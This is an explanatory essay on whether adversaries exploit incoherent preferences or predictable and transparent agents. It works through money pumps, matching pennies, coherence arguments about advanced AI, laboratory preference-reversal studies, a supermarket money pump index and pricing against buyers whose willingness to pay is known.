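# Whether adversaries punish incoherence or punish being predictable and transparent

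## Coherence, predictability and transparency as three different properties

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. A standard way to criticize a pattern of choice is to show that someone else could profit from it. Suppose a person will pay a few cents to swap her tea for coffee, a few more to swap the coffee for cocoa, and a few more to swap the cocoa for tea. After three trades she has her tea back but has lost the fees. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Many writers have concluded that an agent needs consistent preferences, and is under pressure to acquire them, if it has *adversaries*, meaning parties that gain from its loss and choose what it will face.

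Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, complicates the claim that adversaries punish incoherence. A poker player with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose all her money because the other players can tell when she is bluffing. She might do better to bluff at random, or to hide what she is after. In other games, a player does better by making a *commitment*, which means binding herself in advance to an act she might not want to perform when the time comes. All of this can look like inconsistency to an observer. It is then unclear whether adversaries are punishing incoherence, predictability or transparency, especially since people use "irrational", "predictable" and "easy to read" almost interchangeably.

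### The argument from exploitation

Consistency here has a technical meaning, which rests on the idea of expected utility. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth £3 on average: half of ten, minus half of four. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from this example and then generalizes it. Utilities, numbers that express how desirable the agent finds each outcome, take the place of pounds, and the agent's degrees of belief take the place of known chances. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

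EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a),

where the sum runs over every state *s* that the world might be in, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in that state, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in it. An *expected-utility maximizer* picks the option for which this sum is highest.

An agent has *coherence* when its choices can be represented as maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function, even if it never calculates that value. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes a hospital administrator who may never let himself put a price on a life. If he saves as many lives as his budget allows, he will still fund the cheap ways of saving a life and refuse the expensive ones, as though he had a price in mind. In the usual version of the mathematical result, preferences can be represented this way if and only if they meet four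 conditions. Completeness means that, of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, it likes A at least as well as C. Continuity means that if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.

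The argument from exploitation to coherence then has three steps.

1. If one cannot represent an agent's choices in this way, an adversary can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Agents under enough pressure do not go on taking sure losses.
3. So agents under enough pressure will choose as expected-utility maximizers do.

Writers on AI safety usually state the argument in terms of sufficiently advanced artificial agents. Thornley (2023) sets out this version in *There are no coherence theorems* and rejects it. He denies that any theorem establishes step 1, chiefly because of completeness. Bales also finds step 1 unsupported, but because of continuity, and he doubts step 2 as well.

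*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) points out that any history of behavior is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The person who paid to go from tea back to tea, for example, might have enjoyed going around the cycle. To call her incoherent, we have to specify beforehand what she is supposed to care about, such as drinks and money, and judge her choices by that.

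The rival claim is that adversaries profit from whatever they can model, and that an inconsistency is one more regularity for them to learn. Bales supplies much of the case for it, though he is arguing about something else. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know which trades the agent will accept. In the story that opens Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments*, for example, the dean has heard from "a little birdie" which contract the professor prefers. The exploiter also has to want to use this knowledge and has to possess the goods. An agent with circular preferences over some rare mineral has little to fear from people who have none of it. Coherent agents can be exploited too. Fraudsters feed people false information, and investors who understand the stock market profit from those who don't. Both methods can work on people with consistent preferences, so an adversary who can't run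 a money pump can switch to one of them.

Bales uses "exploitable" only for sure losses that follow from the structure of an agent's preferences. Comparing the two claims requires a broader definition, because under this one the claim that adversaries punish predictability and transparency would be false by definition. Here, *exploitation* means that an adversary profits at the agent's expense when the agent had an available policy that would have avoided the loss. An agent who loses a fair bet through bad luck has not been exploited.

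### What an adversary can know

"Whatever they can model" covers at least three kinds of knowledge. *Predictability* is how well an adversary can forecast the agent's actual next move. *Transparency of preferences* is how much the adversary knows about the agent's utility function, or about the preferences themselves if they are circular and so have no utility function. *Transparency of policy* is how much the adversary knows about the agent's decision rule, including the probabilities the agent uses when it randomizes. *Opacity* is the lack of either kind of transparency, whether accidental or deliberate. All of these are matters of degree and depend on the adversary. For example, an agent's wife may be able to forecast moves that a business rival can't.

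An agent can be coherent, have a predictable next move, have publicly known preferences or have a publicly known policy without having any of the other three properties. A collector who sends a sealed bid to an auction may be entirely coherent while nobody else in the room knows her taste, her rule for bidding or her bid. A diner who prefers fish to beef, beef to pasta and pasta to fish is incoherent, but if people at the next table overhear him phone in his order, they can predict his dish without knowing his tastes or how he decides. Everybody knows that a beginner at chess wants to win, but her moves follow no steady ranking of positions and nobody can foresee them, including her. A traveler might announce that she will toss a coin between two flights, although she privately prefers one of them enough to pay $10 for it. Her policy is public, but others don't know her preference and can't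 predict which flight she will take. She is also incoherent, since a maximizer would take the flight she prefers.

The distinction people most easily miss is between knowing a policy and knowing a move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a program to play for him, and Alice can pay to inspect it first. Suppose the program makes each throw with probability one third. If inspection shows Alice only these odds, she learns nothing she can use. If it also lets her predict the program's random number generator, she knows the throw and wins every time. The timing of the randomization also matters. If Bob instead chooses at random among three programs, one that plays only rock, one only paper and one only scissors, either kind of inspection reveals the move, because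 the random choice was made before Alice looks.

The difference also matters between parties who would like to cooperate. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend Bob's program $100,000. If the program behaves, each of them gains $20,000; if it steals, Bob gets the whole sum. If Alice cannot inspect the program, she does not lend. Kovařík and colleagues report that when she can learn its actual move for a small fee, there is an equilibrium that leaves both of them better off. When she can learn only the odds, that improvement disappears. Bob can lower the program's chance of behaving to 100/120, about 83 percent, where lending is only just worthwhile for her. Her gain then no longer covers the fee, so she has no reason to inspect, and they end up no better off than without inspection. Bob would have done better if Alice could have learned the actual move, so opacity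 does not always protect the player who has it.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game that separates these properties. The agent and an opponent each show one face of a coin. If the faces match, the opponent wins $1 from the agent; if they differ, the agent wins $1 from the opponent.

Suppose the agent shows heads with probability *q*, and the opponent knows *q* but not the outcome of each toss. If the opponent shows heads, he wins with probability *q* and loses with probability 1 − *q*, for an average of 2*q* − 1. If he shows tails, he averages 1 − 2*q*. He picks whichever is positive, so the agent loses |2*q* − 1| per round on average. At *q* = 0.6 she loses $0.20 per round, or about $200 over a thousand rounds. At *q* = 1 she loses $1 every round. At *q* = 0.5 she loses nothing on average, even though the opponent knows *q*.

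If the opponent can forecast the toss itself, perhaps by watching the player's thumb, and is right with probability *a*, the player loses 2a − 1 per round whatever her odds are. An opponent who is right 55% of the time takes 10 cents a round from her even if her q is exactly 0.5. A fair coin therefore protects her fully against transparency of policy, but not against prediction of the move. This narrows the rival claim, because an opponent can have a perfect model of her policy and earn nothing from it.

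A rule that chooses among moves with set probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. John von Neumann proved that games of this kind always have one that is safe to reveal, and the encyclopedia article *Game theory* dates the modern subject from his work on the question. His minimax theorem covers every game with finitely many moves in which one of two players wins exactly what the other loses. Each such game has a value. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least this much on average, whatever the other does, and the other has a mixed strategy that holds the first player to no more than that. In matching pennies the value is zero, which a fair coin guarantees. But the fair coin also wins nothing on average against an opponent who shows heads every time, while an attentive player could win a dollar a round.

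### Why a maximizer may mix and need not

When the options are heads and tails, expected-utility theory does not recommend tossing a fair coin to choose between them. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that a maximizer will randomize only among options between which she is indifferent, since if one were better she ought to choose it more often. If she is indifferent, every mixture is exactly as good as every other and as good as not mixing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove the same point for games. In an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), every move that a player makes with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies; otherwise she could gain by shifting its probability to a better move.

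Suppose a maximizer believes that her opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails. Heads and tails then both have an expected value of zero for her, so she breaks the tie alphabetically and shows heads. She is as coherent as the player who flips a coin and, by her own beliefs, does just as well. But an opponent who knows her tie-breaking rule wins $1 from her in every round.

After a few losses she would presumably expect heads from him and switch to tails. But if she computes the switch from past rounds by a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can compute it too and play tails as well. If an agent never randomizes, a fully transparent policy makes it predictable, provided the adversary also sees the information on which it acts. Such an agent's beliefs will be wrong round after round, and the four conditions on preferences don't prevent this.

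The theoretical answer changes once the agent is choosing among policies that her opponent may discover. In *Reinterpreting mixed strategy equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) model players who each attach some probability to the opponent finding out their mixed strategy. They show that in nearly all two-person games, the ordinary mixed equilibria can be approximated by equilibria in which almost every player has a strict reason for what he does. In a simplified version with pennies, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her opponent has learned q, and that otherwise he guesses at random. Her expected loss is 0.01 × |2q − 1|, which is never more than a cent but has exactly one minimum, at q = 0.5, so she is no longer indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein similarly observe that tax authorities want taxpayers to know the audit odds and are far from indifferent about what those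 odds are.

A player who tosses a coin to decide between heads and tails can look incoherent to an observer who doesn't know about the coin. The observer sees her choose heads, then tails, then tails again, in what looks like the same situation each time. If every choice reveals a strict preference, she prefers heads to tails and tails to heads. But she may instead be indifferent, or have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which she regards neither option as at least as good as the other. Osborne and Rubinstein add two more explanations: her choice may depend on something the observer can't see, such as her mood, or the "player" may be a population in which half the members always show heads and half always show tails.

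Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. If offered a cent for showing heads, an indifferent agent will show heads every time, whereas an agent with a gap may not change its behavior. Gaps violate completeness, so under this test an agent that ignores the cent is incoherent. The test can give the wrong result in matching pennies. If her opponent learns her odds, a player who raises her probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 to collect the cent more often gains an average of a tenth of a cent per round but loses 20 cents, so she does best to stay at 0.5. An observer who overlooks the opponent will see her pass up the cent half the time and conclude that she is incoherent, although she is maximizing expected dollars over the policies available to her.

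### Knowing a goal and knowing a move

Skill can make an agent unpredictable, as tossing a coin can, even when everybody knows what the agent wants. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses as its main example Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win, but they could not say where it would move, because anyone who could predict its moves exactly could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Similarly, a weak player facing a champion grows surer of how the game will end, and less sure of the next move, as the champion gets stronger.

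Being unsure of Deep Blue's next move is different from being unsure how a coin will land. A second program, RandomBlue, could draw each move at random from the probabilities that a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Her forecast of the next move would be the same for both programs, but her forecast of the result would be very different. If Deep Blue made a move she thought unlikely, she would infer that it had seen something she missed and expect to lose sooner, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue would make her expect an easier win.

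An adversary can know an agent's preferences almost completely and still predict very little of its behaviour. Whether he can profit from the preferences alone depends on what he controls. Knowing that a chess champion wants to win doesn't help her opponent during the game, but a seller who knows the most that a buyer would pay can use that knowledge because he sets the price. Unlike the unpredictability of a fair coin, unpredictability that comes from skill disappears when a stronger forecaster arrives. Arbital concedes that it may also fail in very simple, closed domains, where the best play is already common knowledge. It takes no special skill, for example, to foresee how an expert will play noughts and crosses.

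### How losses change behavior

The claim that agents under pressure stop taking losses is true only if some process changes their behavior in response to losses. *Selection* can refer to any such process, but there are at least four kinds, and they require different things of the agent.

In learning, the losing agent itself changes. AI Impacts lists four conditions for this: the agent must be able to detect the flaw, the likely loss must be large enough to bother about, the prospect of loss must move the agent toward coherence (rather than lead it to conclude that losing money is fine), and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Detection alone can be slow. A player who chooses heads with probability 0.6 expects to be down $20 after a hundred rounds, about twice the typical swing from luck over that many rounds. If she chooses heads with probability 0.51, she needs around ten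 thousand rounds before her losses stand out as clearly.

In redesign, someone other than the agent, such as an engineer or employer, makes the change, and the agent may notice nothing. The loss that matters is the designer's. The designer may leave the agent's preferences as they are and instead make it randomize its choices, keep information secret or refuse to trade with strangers.

Under competition, no individual has to change. Players who lean toward heads run out of money and leave, and those who remain lose less. Only losses relative to rivals matter, and a harmful flaw can survive if it comes with something useful. Bales gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. Such a board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each director's own ranking is consistent, yet these boards persist in highly competitive markets. He infers that the flaw does them little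 harm or that voting brings benefits that outweigh it. The example isn't decisive, and he doesn't claim it is, but it is a reason not to infer quickly that whatever survives competition is coherent.

Evolution selects inherited behavior for its effect on survival and reproduction, whether or not the animal wants either. Osborne and Rubinstein call a behavior evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants that behaves differently does worse and dies out. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors with a small reward for ties, have no evolutionarily stable behavior, even when mixed strategies are allowed. A population can also evolve so that half its members always play heads and the other half always play tails. An adversary then can't predict a stranger's move but can predict the move of a member it has met before.

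Any of these processes will tend to keep a change that reduces the loss, whether the change makes the agent more coherent or only harder to read. To find out which of the two happened in a given case, one has to ask:

1. What did the adversary have to know: the agent's preferences, its policy, its next move, or some combination of these? In matching pennies at q = 0.6, he had to know only which way the player leaned.
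2. What did the agent lose, compared with the best policy it had available? She lost $0.20 per round.
3. What stopped the loss, and through which kind of selection? A fair coin would do it, whether she learned to use one or a coach handed it to her.
4. Was the repaired agent coherent? She was, and if she had believed all along that her opponent was guessing at random, she had been coherent while she was losing too.

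## A trader with cyclic preferences

Cyclic preferences are the strongest support for the claim that adversaries punish incoherence, because an adversary can profit from them while knowing almost nothing about the agent. Suppose a trader can own one of three items. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she will pay $1 for any swap that gets her an item she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer offers her C, then B, then A. She accepts each time, and after three swaps she owns A again and is $3 poorer.

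No utility function fits these choices, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. The dealer has also exploited her, because she could have refused all three swaps and kept A and the $3.

### A dealer who knows nothing about her

The dealer in this story knew which item to offer next. Suppose he knows nothing about her tastes. He tosses a coin to choose one of the two items she doesn't own and offers to swap it for hers plus $1. Whichever item she holds, she prefers exactly one of the other two, so on average she accepts half of his offers and he earns 50 cents per offer for as long as he keeps going.

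A trader who consistently ranks A over B over C, and who would pay $1 for any improvement, pays at most two fees. If she starts with C and the dealer offers B first, she pays for B, later pays for A, and then refuses everything. On average, the dealer gets $1.50 from her if she starts with C, $1 if she starts with B and nothing if she starts with A. She ends up with the item she likes best, which is worth more to her than the fees. A consistent ranking protects her from this dealer, though a seller who can predict a buyer's choices may still inflict a sure loss on some consistent maximizers.

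The dealer can double his income from the cyclic trader by not offering the item she has just given up, even if he learns nothing about her tastes. After swapping A for C, she would refuse A but accept B, and after then swapping C for B, she would refuse C but accept A. From her first swap on, he earns $1 on every further offer, as much as a dealer who knows her preferences, so their transparency is worth almost nothing to him. He does need a fee she will accept, but he can find one by starting low.

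He can manage with so little knowledge because she accepts the swaps that take her around the cycle and refuses the others, and he loses nothing when she refuses.

### Why noise does not protect her

Suppose the trader tries to protect herself by being unpredictable, accepting a swap she wants only with probability *p*. She then loses an average of *p* dollars per such offer, or *p*/2 per offer from the dealer who tosses a coin. At *p* = 0.5, nobody can predict whether she will accept a swap she wants, but she still loses an average of 50 cents each time someone offers her one. Her loss reaches zero only at *p* = 0, when she no longer trades.

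Some kinds of noise increase her losses. If she also accepts swaps she doesn't want, with probability *r*, the coin-tossing dealer earns (*p* + *r*)/2 per offer.

A fair coin worked in matching pennies because the opponent risked a dollar on every guess, so his wins and losses could cancel. The dealer earns either $1 or nothing on each offer, so his average gain can't be negative however the trader randomizes. Randomizing can protect an agent when the opponent has to commit to a guess that may be wrong, as in some contests between people and between predators and prey, but not if the opponent loses nothing by being wrong.

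### What the pump assumes

The pump works only if the fee for each swap is no more than the trader will pay for it. Suppose she would pay $1 to get A instead of B, or B instead of C, but only 5 cents to get C instead of A. A dealer who always charges $1 can sell her at most two swaps. She then holds A, refuses any further swap at that price, and looks just like a trader with a consistent ranking. To keep the pump going, the dealer has to charge less for the swap from A to C, which means finding out how much she will pay for it.

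The dealer must also have the items in stock and be able to make offers for free. If each offer costs him 30 cents in time and storage, the coin-tossing dealer loses money whenever *p* is below 0.6, and the dealer who never offers back the last item loses money whenever *p* is below 0.3. Noise can therefore drive away a dealer who has costs, but only because the trader then trades too rarely to cover them.

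The dealer must also have no rivals. If another dealer offers the same swaps for 50 cents and she accepts, competition can push the fee down toward the cost of making the trade. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even if their preferences are non-standard. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that when trading is costly, sure-loss trades are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behavior. These theorems concern preferences over time, so they don't apply directly to a trader whose preferences cycle among three items, but they suggest that a pump works best for a dealer without competitors.

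Finally, the trader must compare only the item in her hand with the item on offer, without remembering earlier swaps or looking ahead to later ones. Suppose she knows that the dealer has planned exactly three swaps and will leave at her first refusal. She would accept the third swap if she reached it, so accepting the second means ending with A and $3 less. She would rather keep C and be $1 down, so she refuses the second swap. She still accepts the first, because she prefers C to A, and the pump stops after one fee. If the dealer never stops making offers, however, she has no last offer to reason back from.

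The most direct repair is to drop one preference from the cycle. If she instead prefers A to C, she has a consistent ranking and the dealer can take at most two fees from her. She might not welcome the change, though. Bales imagines an AI system with cyclic preferences that is designing its own successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it regards this spending as worse than useless.

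### Avoiding the pump without maximizing expected utility

The pump is a good argument against cycles, but a trader can have no cycles in her preferences and still not maximize expected utility. Thornley's objection concerns agents with preferential gaps. Suppose a trader owns a Fabergé egg and the dealer has her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither to the other, and a dollar or two either way doesn't change that. She might pay $1 to swap the egg for the album and then $1 to swap back, leaving her with the egg and $2 less.

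Thornley proposes preventing this with a rule that she never choose anything she likes strictly less than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg, so she won't accept the egg minus $2. She keeps the album, and the dealer has earned $1 at most. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she had none between the egg and the album. She still has the gap, so she still violates completeness. Thornley concludes that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility, where a *dominated strategy* is a plan that leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.

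He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and that it knows which trades are coming and can reason back from the later ones. The cyclic trader fails the first condition. If she adopted the rule anyway, she would swap A for C and then refuse B, because she likes B less than the A she gave up, so the dealer would get only $1 from her. But she would be keeping C even though she prefers B. Memory can protect her, as it protects the owner of the egg, only if she is willing to act against one of her preferences.

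A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a short theorem about an agent that can name the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If nobody can profit by leading such an agent around a cycle, its preferences are transitive. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter had assumed completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. The commenter thought the point about completeness was already well known, and agreed that coherence arguments alone cannot show that an AI system will pursue goals.

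Bales gives another reply in a note. He takes Thornley to be asking whether advanced AI will decide by maximizing expected utility, while his own question is whether maximization is a good model of its behavior. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his question, though he doesn't work this out. The egg and the album show how the two questions could have different answers. A trader who starts with the egg, pays $1 for the album and refuses to go back behaves like a maximizer who values the album more. Her choices fail to fit a utility function only if, on another day, she starts with the album, pays $1 for the egg and again refuses to go back. Someone who sees her on only one of those days could model her as a maximizer without making mistakes.

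Bales's own counterexample is an agent that violates continuity. It prefers A to B and B to C, but it will never accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance at A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of C, and the same penny to remove a 0.01 percent risk. Each payment removes a risk, so it is not a sure loss, though it looks extravagant. Bales doubts that adversaries could easily profit from such an agent. If a stranger promised it something infinitely valuable for £100, it would still have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

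### A force of unknown strength

Even if the money pump cannot guarantee coherence, it might make coherence more likely. Grace (2021) defends this weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, on the grounds that an incoherent agent and its makers both have an incentive to make it coherent, and that coherent competitors have an advantage over it.

Grace also answers the objection that any history of behavior fits some utility function. She describes an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The owner now pays $6 for less than he could have had for $5. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it was acting on a preference for gym access and a preference for saving money, and weighed them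 differently each time, then it has a reason to change by its own standards, and the people who built it have a reason to change it too.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. In the Allais paradox, for instance, people's choices between pairs of gambles violate independence. She also suggests that other forces may have pushed humans toward apparent incoherence, because hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

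Bales reaches a conclusion similar to Grace's. He expects the risk of exploitation to push AI systems toward approximating expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they encounter often and where exploitation is a serious danger. He does not expect them to become exact maximizers, because the effort needed to remove remaining inconsistencies could go into something else, such as understanding financial markets. Exact maximization is also computationally intractable when the possible states of the world are described in fine detail.

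### Running the pump on people

Researchers have run money pumps on real people in the laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript of Sarah Lichtenstein interviewing a male student about two bets. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. On average, each was worth about 385 points. He chose B over A three times but valued A at 550 points and B at 400. Psychologists call this pattern *preference reversal*.

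Lichtenstein sold him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, and bought B back for 401. He noticed immediately that he had lost 149 points, but he was still reluctant to change his price for A or his preference for B, because neither change would match what he felt. He said that lowering his price for A to 399 would only make him "look rational", and that he would not be happier playing A than B.

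*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes experiments in which Chu and Chu forced participants through a cycle of trades that lost them real money each time their choices and valuations conflicted. The participants quickly stopped giving answers that the experimenters could exploit, even on new pairs of bets. In later experiments by Cherry and Shogren, hypothetical examples of money pumps had a similar effect, though no one lost money.

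These experiments are good evidence that people can learn to be consistent from being pumped, at least about bets like the ones that cost them money, but weaker evidence that they learn this in ordinary life. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets where nobody pumped them. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversal did not. The researchers argue that outside the laboratory, transparent money pumping is found mostly in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. Such a rule would stop the dealer with the three items without making the trader's preferences any less cyclic.

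### Measuring inconsistency at the supermarket

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used supermarket records to try to measure how much money ordinary people's preference cycles expose to exploiters. When a shopper buys one basket although another would have cost no more, economists say she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one of the rejected baskets was strictly cheaper. The money pump index measures how much money an exploiter could extract from each violation.

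Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives the example of a shopper who pays $11 for basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost $8. On another trip, at different prices, she pays $9 for basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost $7. Each time, she passes up a cheaper basket that she buys on the other trip. Someone could have bought each basket at the other trip's prices, for $15 in total, and sold her both for the $20 she actually paid. The index is the $5 profit divided by the $20 she spent, or 25 percent.

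Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households violated GARP at least once. The average index among those households was about 6 percent, or $12.80 on average monthly food spending of $213. They checked only cycles of two, three or four periods because the number of longer cycles is enormous. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues later proved that computing the exact average is hard in general. Kader estimated it by random sampling over cycles of every length and got 6.07 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for the short cycles. For half of the households the figure was between 3.5 and 8 percent, and the highest was almost 28 percent.

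The index covers only spending in the periods that form a cycle, so the $12.80 is not lost every month. Among households with violations, the median number of conflicting pairs was two out of a possible 325. At $213 a period, 6 percent of the spending in two such pairs comes to about $51 over two years, or less than 1 percent of what the household spent on food.

Some of these violations may not be inconsistencies. The researchers used shelf prices because they could see a coupon only when someone redeemed it. When they allowed for price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, errors could explain every violation. They acknowledge that their test is biased toward this result, but even when they cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size, the test ruled out error as the explanation in only about 5 percent of cases.

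Passing the test would also have been weak evidence of stable preferences. When simulated shoppers divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, far fewer than among the real households.

The index is also not evidence that anyone exploited these households. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. Unlike the dealer who tosses a coin, the arbitrager would have to know in advance what the household was going to buy, and be able to buy each basket at the other period's prices. In Kader's example, he could buy basket 2 for $8 on the first trip, store it and sell it for $9 on the second. But to make the remaining $4, he would have to buy basket 1 at the second trip's prices and sell it at the first trip's, which he could do only if the old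 prices returned or different stores offered both sets of prices at once.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) finds no correlation between people's consistency in experiments and their consistency in supermarket purchases. Someone hoping to exploit inconsistent shoppers therefore could not identify them by how inconsistently they choose between bets in an experiment.

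## A buyer whose willingness to pay is known

The dealer with three items could profit without knowing the trader's tastes, because her preferences were circular. A seller can also take almost all of a consistent buyer's gain from a purchase, but he has to know the most she would pay. Economists call this feature of her utility function her *willingness to pay*, or her value for the item.

Suppose a buyer values an item at *v* dollars. The seller has no costs and names one price, which the buyer can accept or refuse. If she buys at price *p*, she gains *v* − *p*, her *consumer surplus*, and he earns *p*. He knows only that *v* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The item then sells at price *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so he earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. At that price, the half of buyers with values above 0.5 buy and gain 0.25 on average, so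 a buyer's expected gain before she knows her own value is 0.125.

If the seller knows *v*, he charges *v*, or slightly less to make sure she accepts, and she gains nothing. His average earnings rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Half of the increase is money that buyers with values above 0.5 used to keep, and the other half comes from new sales to buyers with values below 0.5.

The buyer maximizes expected utility in both cases, and her coherence helps the seller. Knowing *v* would be useless to him if he couldn't also count on her to accept any price below it. He can predict that she will if she is a maximizer who decides after hearing the price.

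### Three ways to refuse

Suppose the seller knows *v* and the buyer wants to bring his price down. She might refuse every price with the same probability, say 30 percent. He earns 0.7*p* on average at any price up to *v*, so *v* is still his best price. His income falls by 30 percent, but she gains nothing. The probability of refusal doesn't affect which price is best for the seller, whereas in matching pennies the odds of the coin determined whether the opponent had a profitable guess.

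The buyer does better with a binding rule to accept price *p* with probability 1 − *p*/*v*. The seller then earns *p*(1 − *p*/*v*) on average, so the seller's best price is *v*/2. She accepts that price half the time and gains *v*/2 when she does, for an average of *v*/4. Averaged over all values of *v*, this is 0.125, the same as buyers gain when the seller doesn't know their values. But buyers with values below two thirds do better under the rule than they would by hiding their values, and those with higher values do worse.

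Best of all is a binding refusal to pay more than some low threshold, such as one cent. The seller earns a cent if he charges a cent and nothing if he charges more, so he charges a cent and she keeps almost all of *v*. For a buyer with a value of $1, the results are:

| Buyer's policy | Seller's price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any price up to $1 | $1.00 | 100% | $0 | $1.00 |
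| Refuses every price 30% of the time | $1.00 | 70% | $0 | $0.70 |
| Accepts *p* with probability 1 − *p* | $0.50 | 50% | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Refuses anything above one cent | $0.01 | 100% | $0.99 | $0.01 |

Both successful policies depend on the buyer's commitment. Once the seller has named a price below *v*, she would rather pay it than go without, so either policy may require her to refuse an offer she would like to accept. If the seller doubts that she will refuse, he charges *v*. She might convince him by sending a friend to the shop with only one cent and no way to call her.

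Randomness helps the buyer only if she is less likely to buy at higher prices. Even then it isn't necessary. She misses half of her chances to buy under the 1 − *p*/*v* rule, but with the threshold she misses none unless the seller asks for a price above it.

Her rule works only if the seller knows about it before he sets the price, so she benefits from a transparent policy even though the transparency of her preferences hurts her. The rule also fails if the seller has already committed to a price. If he has posted 90 cents and can't change it, a buyer who can't pay more than one cent goes without an item she values at a dollar. If he has costs, her threshold must at least cover them, which is a problem if she doesn't know what they are.

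Whether the repaired buyer is coherent depends on which choices one looks at. The choices of the buyer with the one-cent threshold fit a utility function, but the wrong one, because she behaves as though the item were worth one cent to her. The buyer who follows the 1 − *p*/*v* rule sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same price, at every price between 0 and *v*. No single value for the item can explain this if she also likes money. Yet she earns more than a buyer who makes the best choice at each price. A maximizer who chose a policy beforehand would pick the lowest threshold that the seller would meet.

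### Refusing a good price today

When a buyer deals with the same seller repeatedly, her purchases can reveal how much she is willing to pay, even if she never says so. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyzes a long relationship of this kind, where the parties may be unable to commit not to exploit what they learn. The buyer then has a reason to refuse prices she would accept if she were buying only once.

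Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, work out when a seller can profit from keeping records. In an illustrative version of their simplest model, half of the customers value a delivery at $10 and half at $4, each customer visits twice, and the seller has no costs. Without records, he does best by charging $10 both times. Only the high-value customers buy, and he earns an average of $10 per customer, compared with $8 if he charged $4 both times.

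With records of who bought, the seller can charge $10 on the first visit, then $10 again to anyone who bought and $4 to anyone who refused. If customers consider only the price in front of them, those with high values pay $20 in total, those with low values pay $4, and the seller averages $12 per customer.

A high-value customer who anticipates this plan refuses the first offer and pays $4 on her second visit, which leaves her $6 better off. To get her to buy both times, the seller must leave her at least that much, so he can charge her at most $14 for two deliveries worth $20 to her. He then averages $9 per customer, halfway between the $10 and $8 he could earn depending on which single price he charged everyone. Acquisti and Varian show algebraically that the same midpoint holds for any two values and any mix of customers. The midpoint can't exceed what the better single price earns, so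 a seller who can commit to his prices never gains from using his records on customers who look ahead.

Suppose the seller ignores this result and asks $8 on the first visit, leaving the second-visit prices unchanged. A high-value customer who buys gains $2 today and nothing next week. If she refuses, she gains nothing today and $6 next week, so she refuses even though the price is $2 below her value. An observer might have seen her pay $9 for the same delivery in a town she will never visit again. If he considered each choice separately, he would conclude that she prefers the delivery to $9 but prefers $8 to the delivery. She is maximizing her total gain over two visits, and he has overlooked how her choice today affects next week's price.

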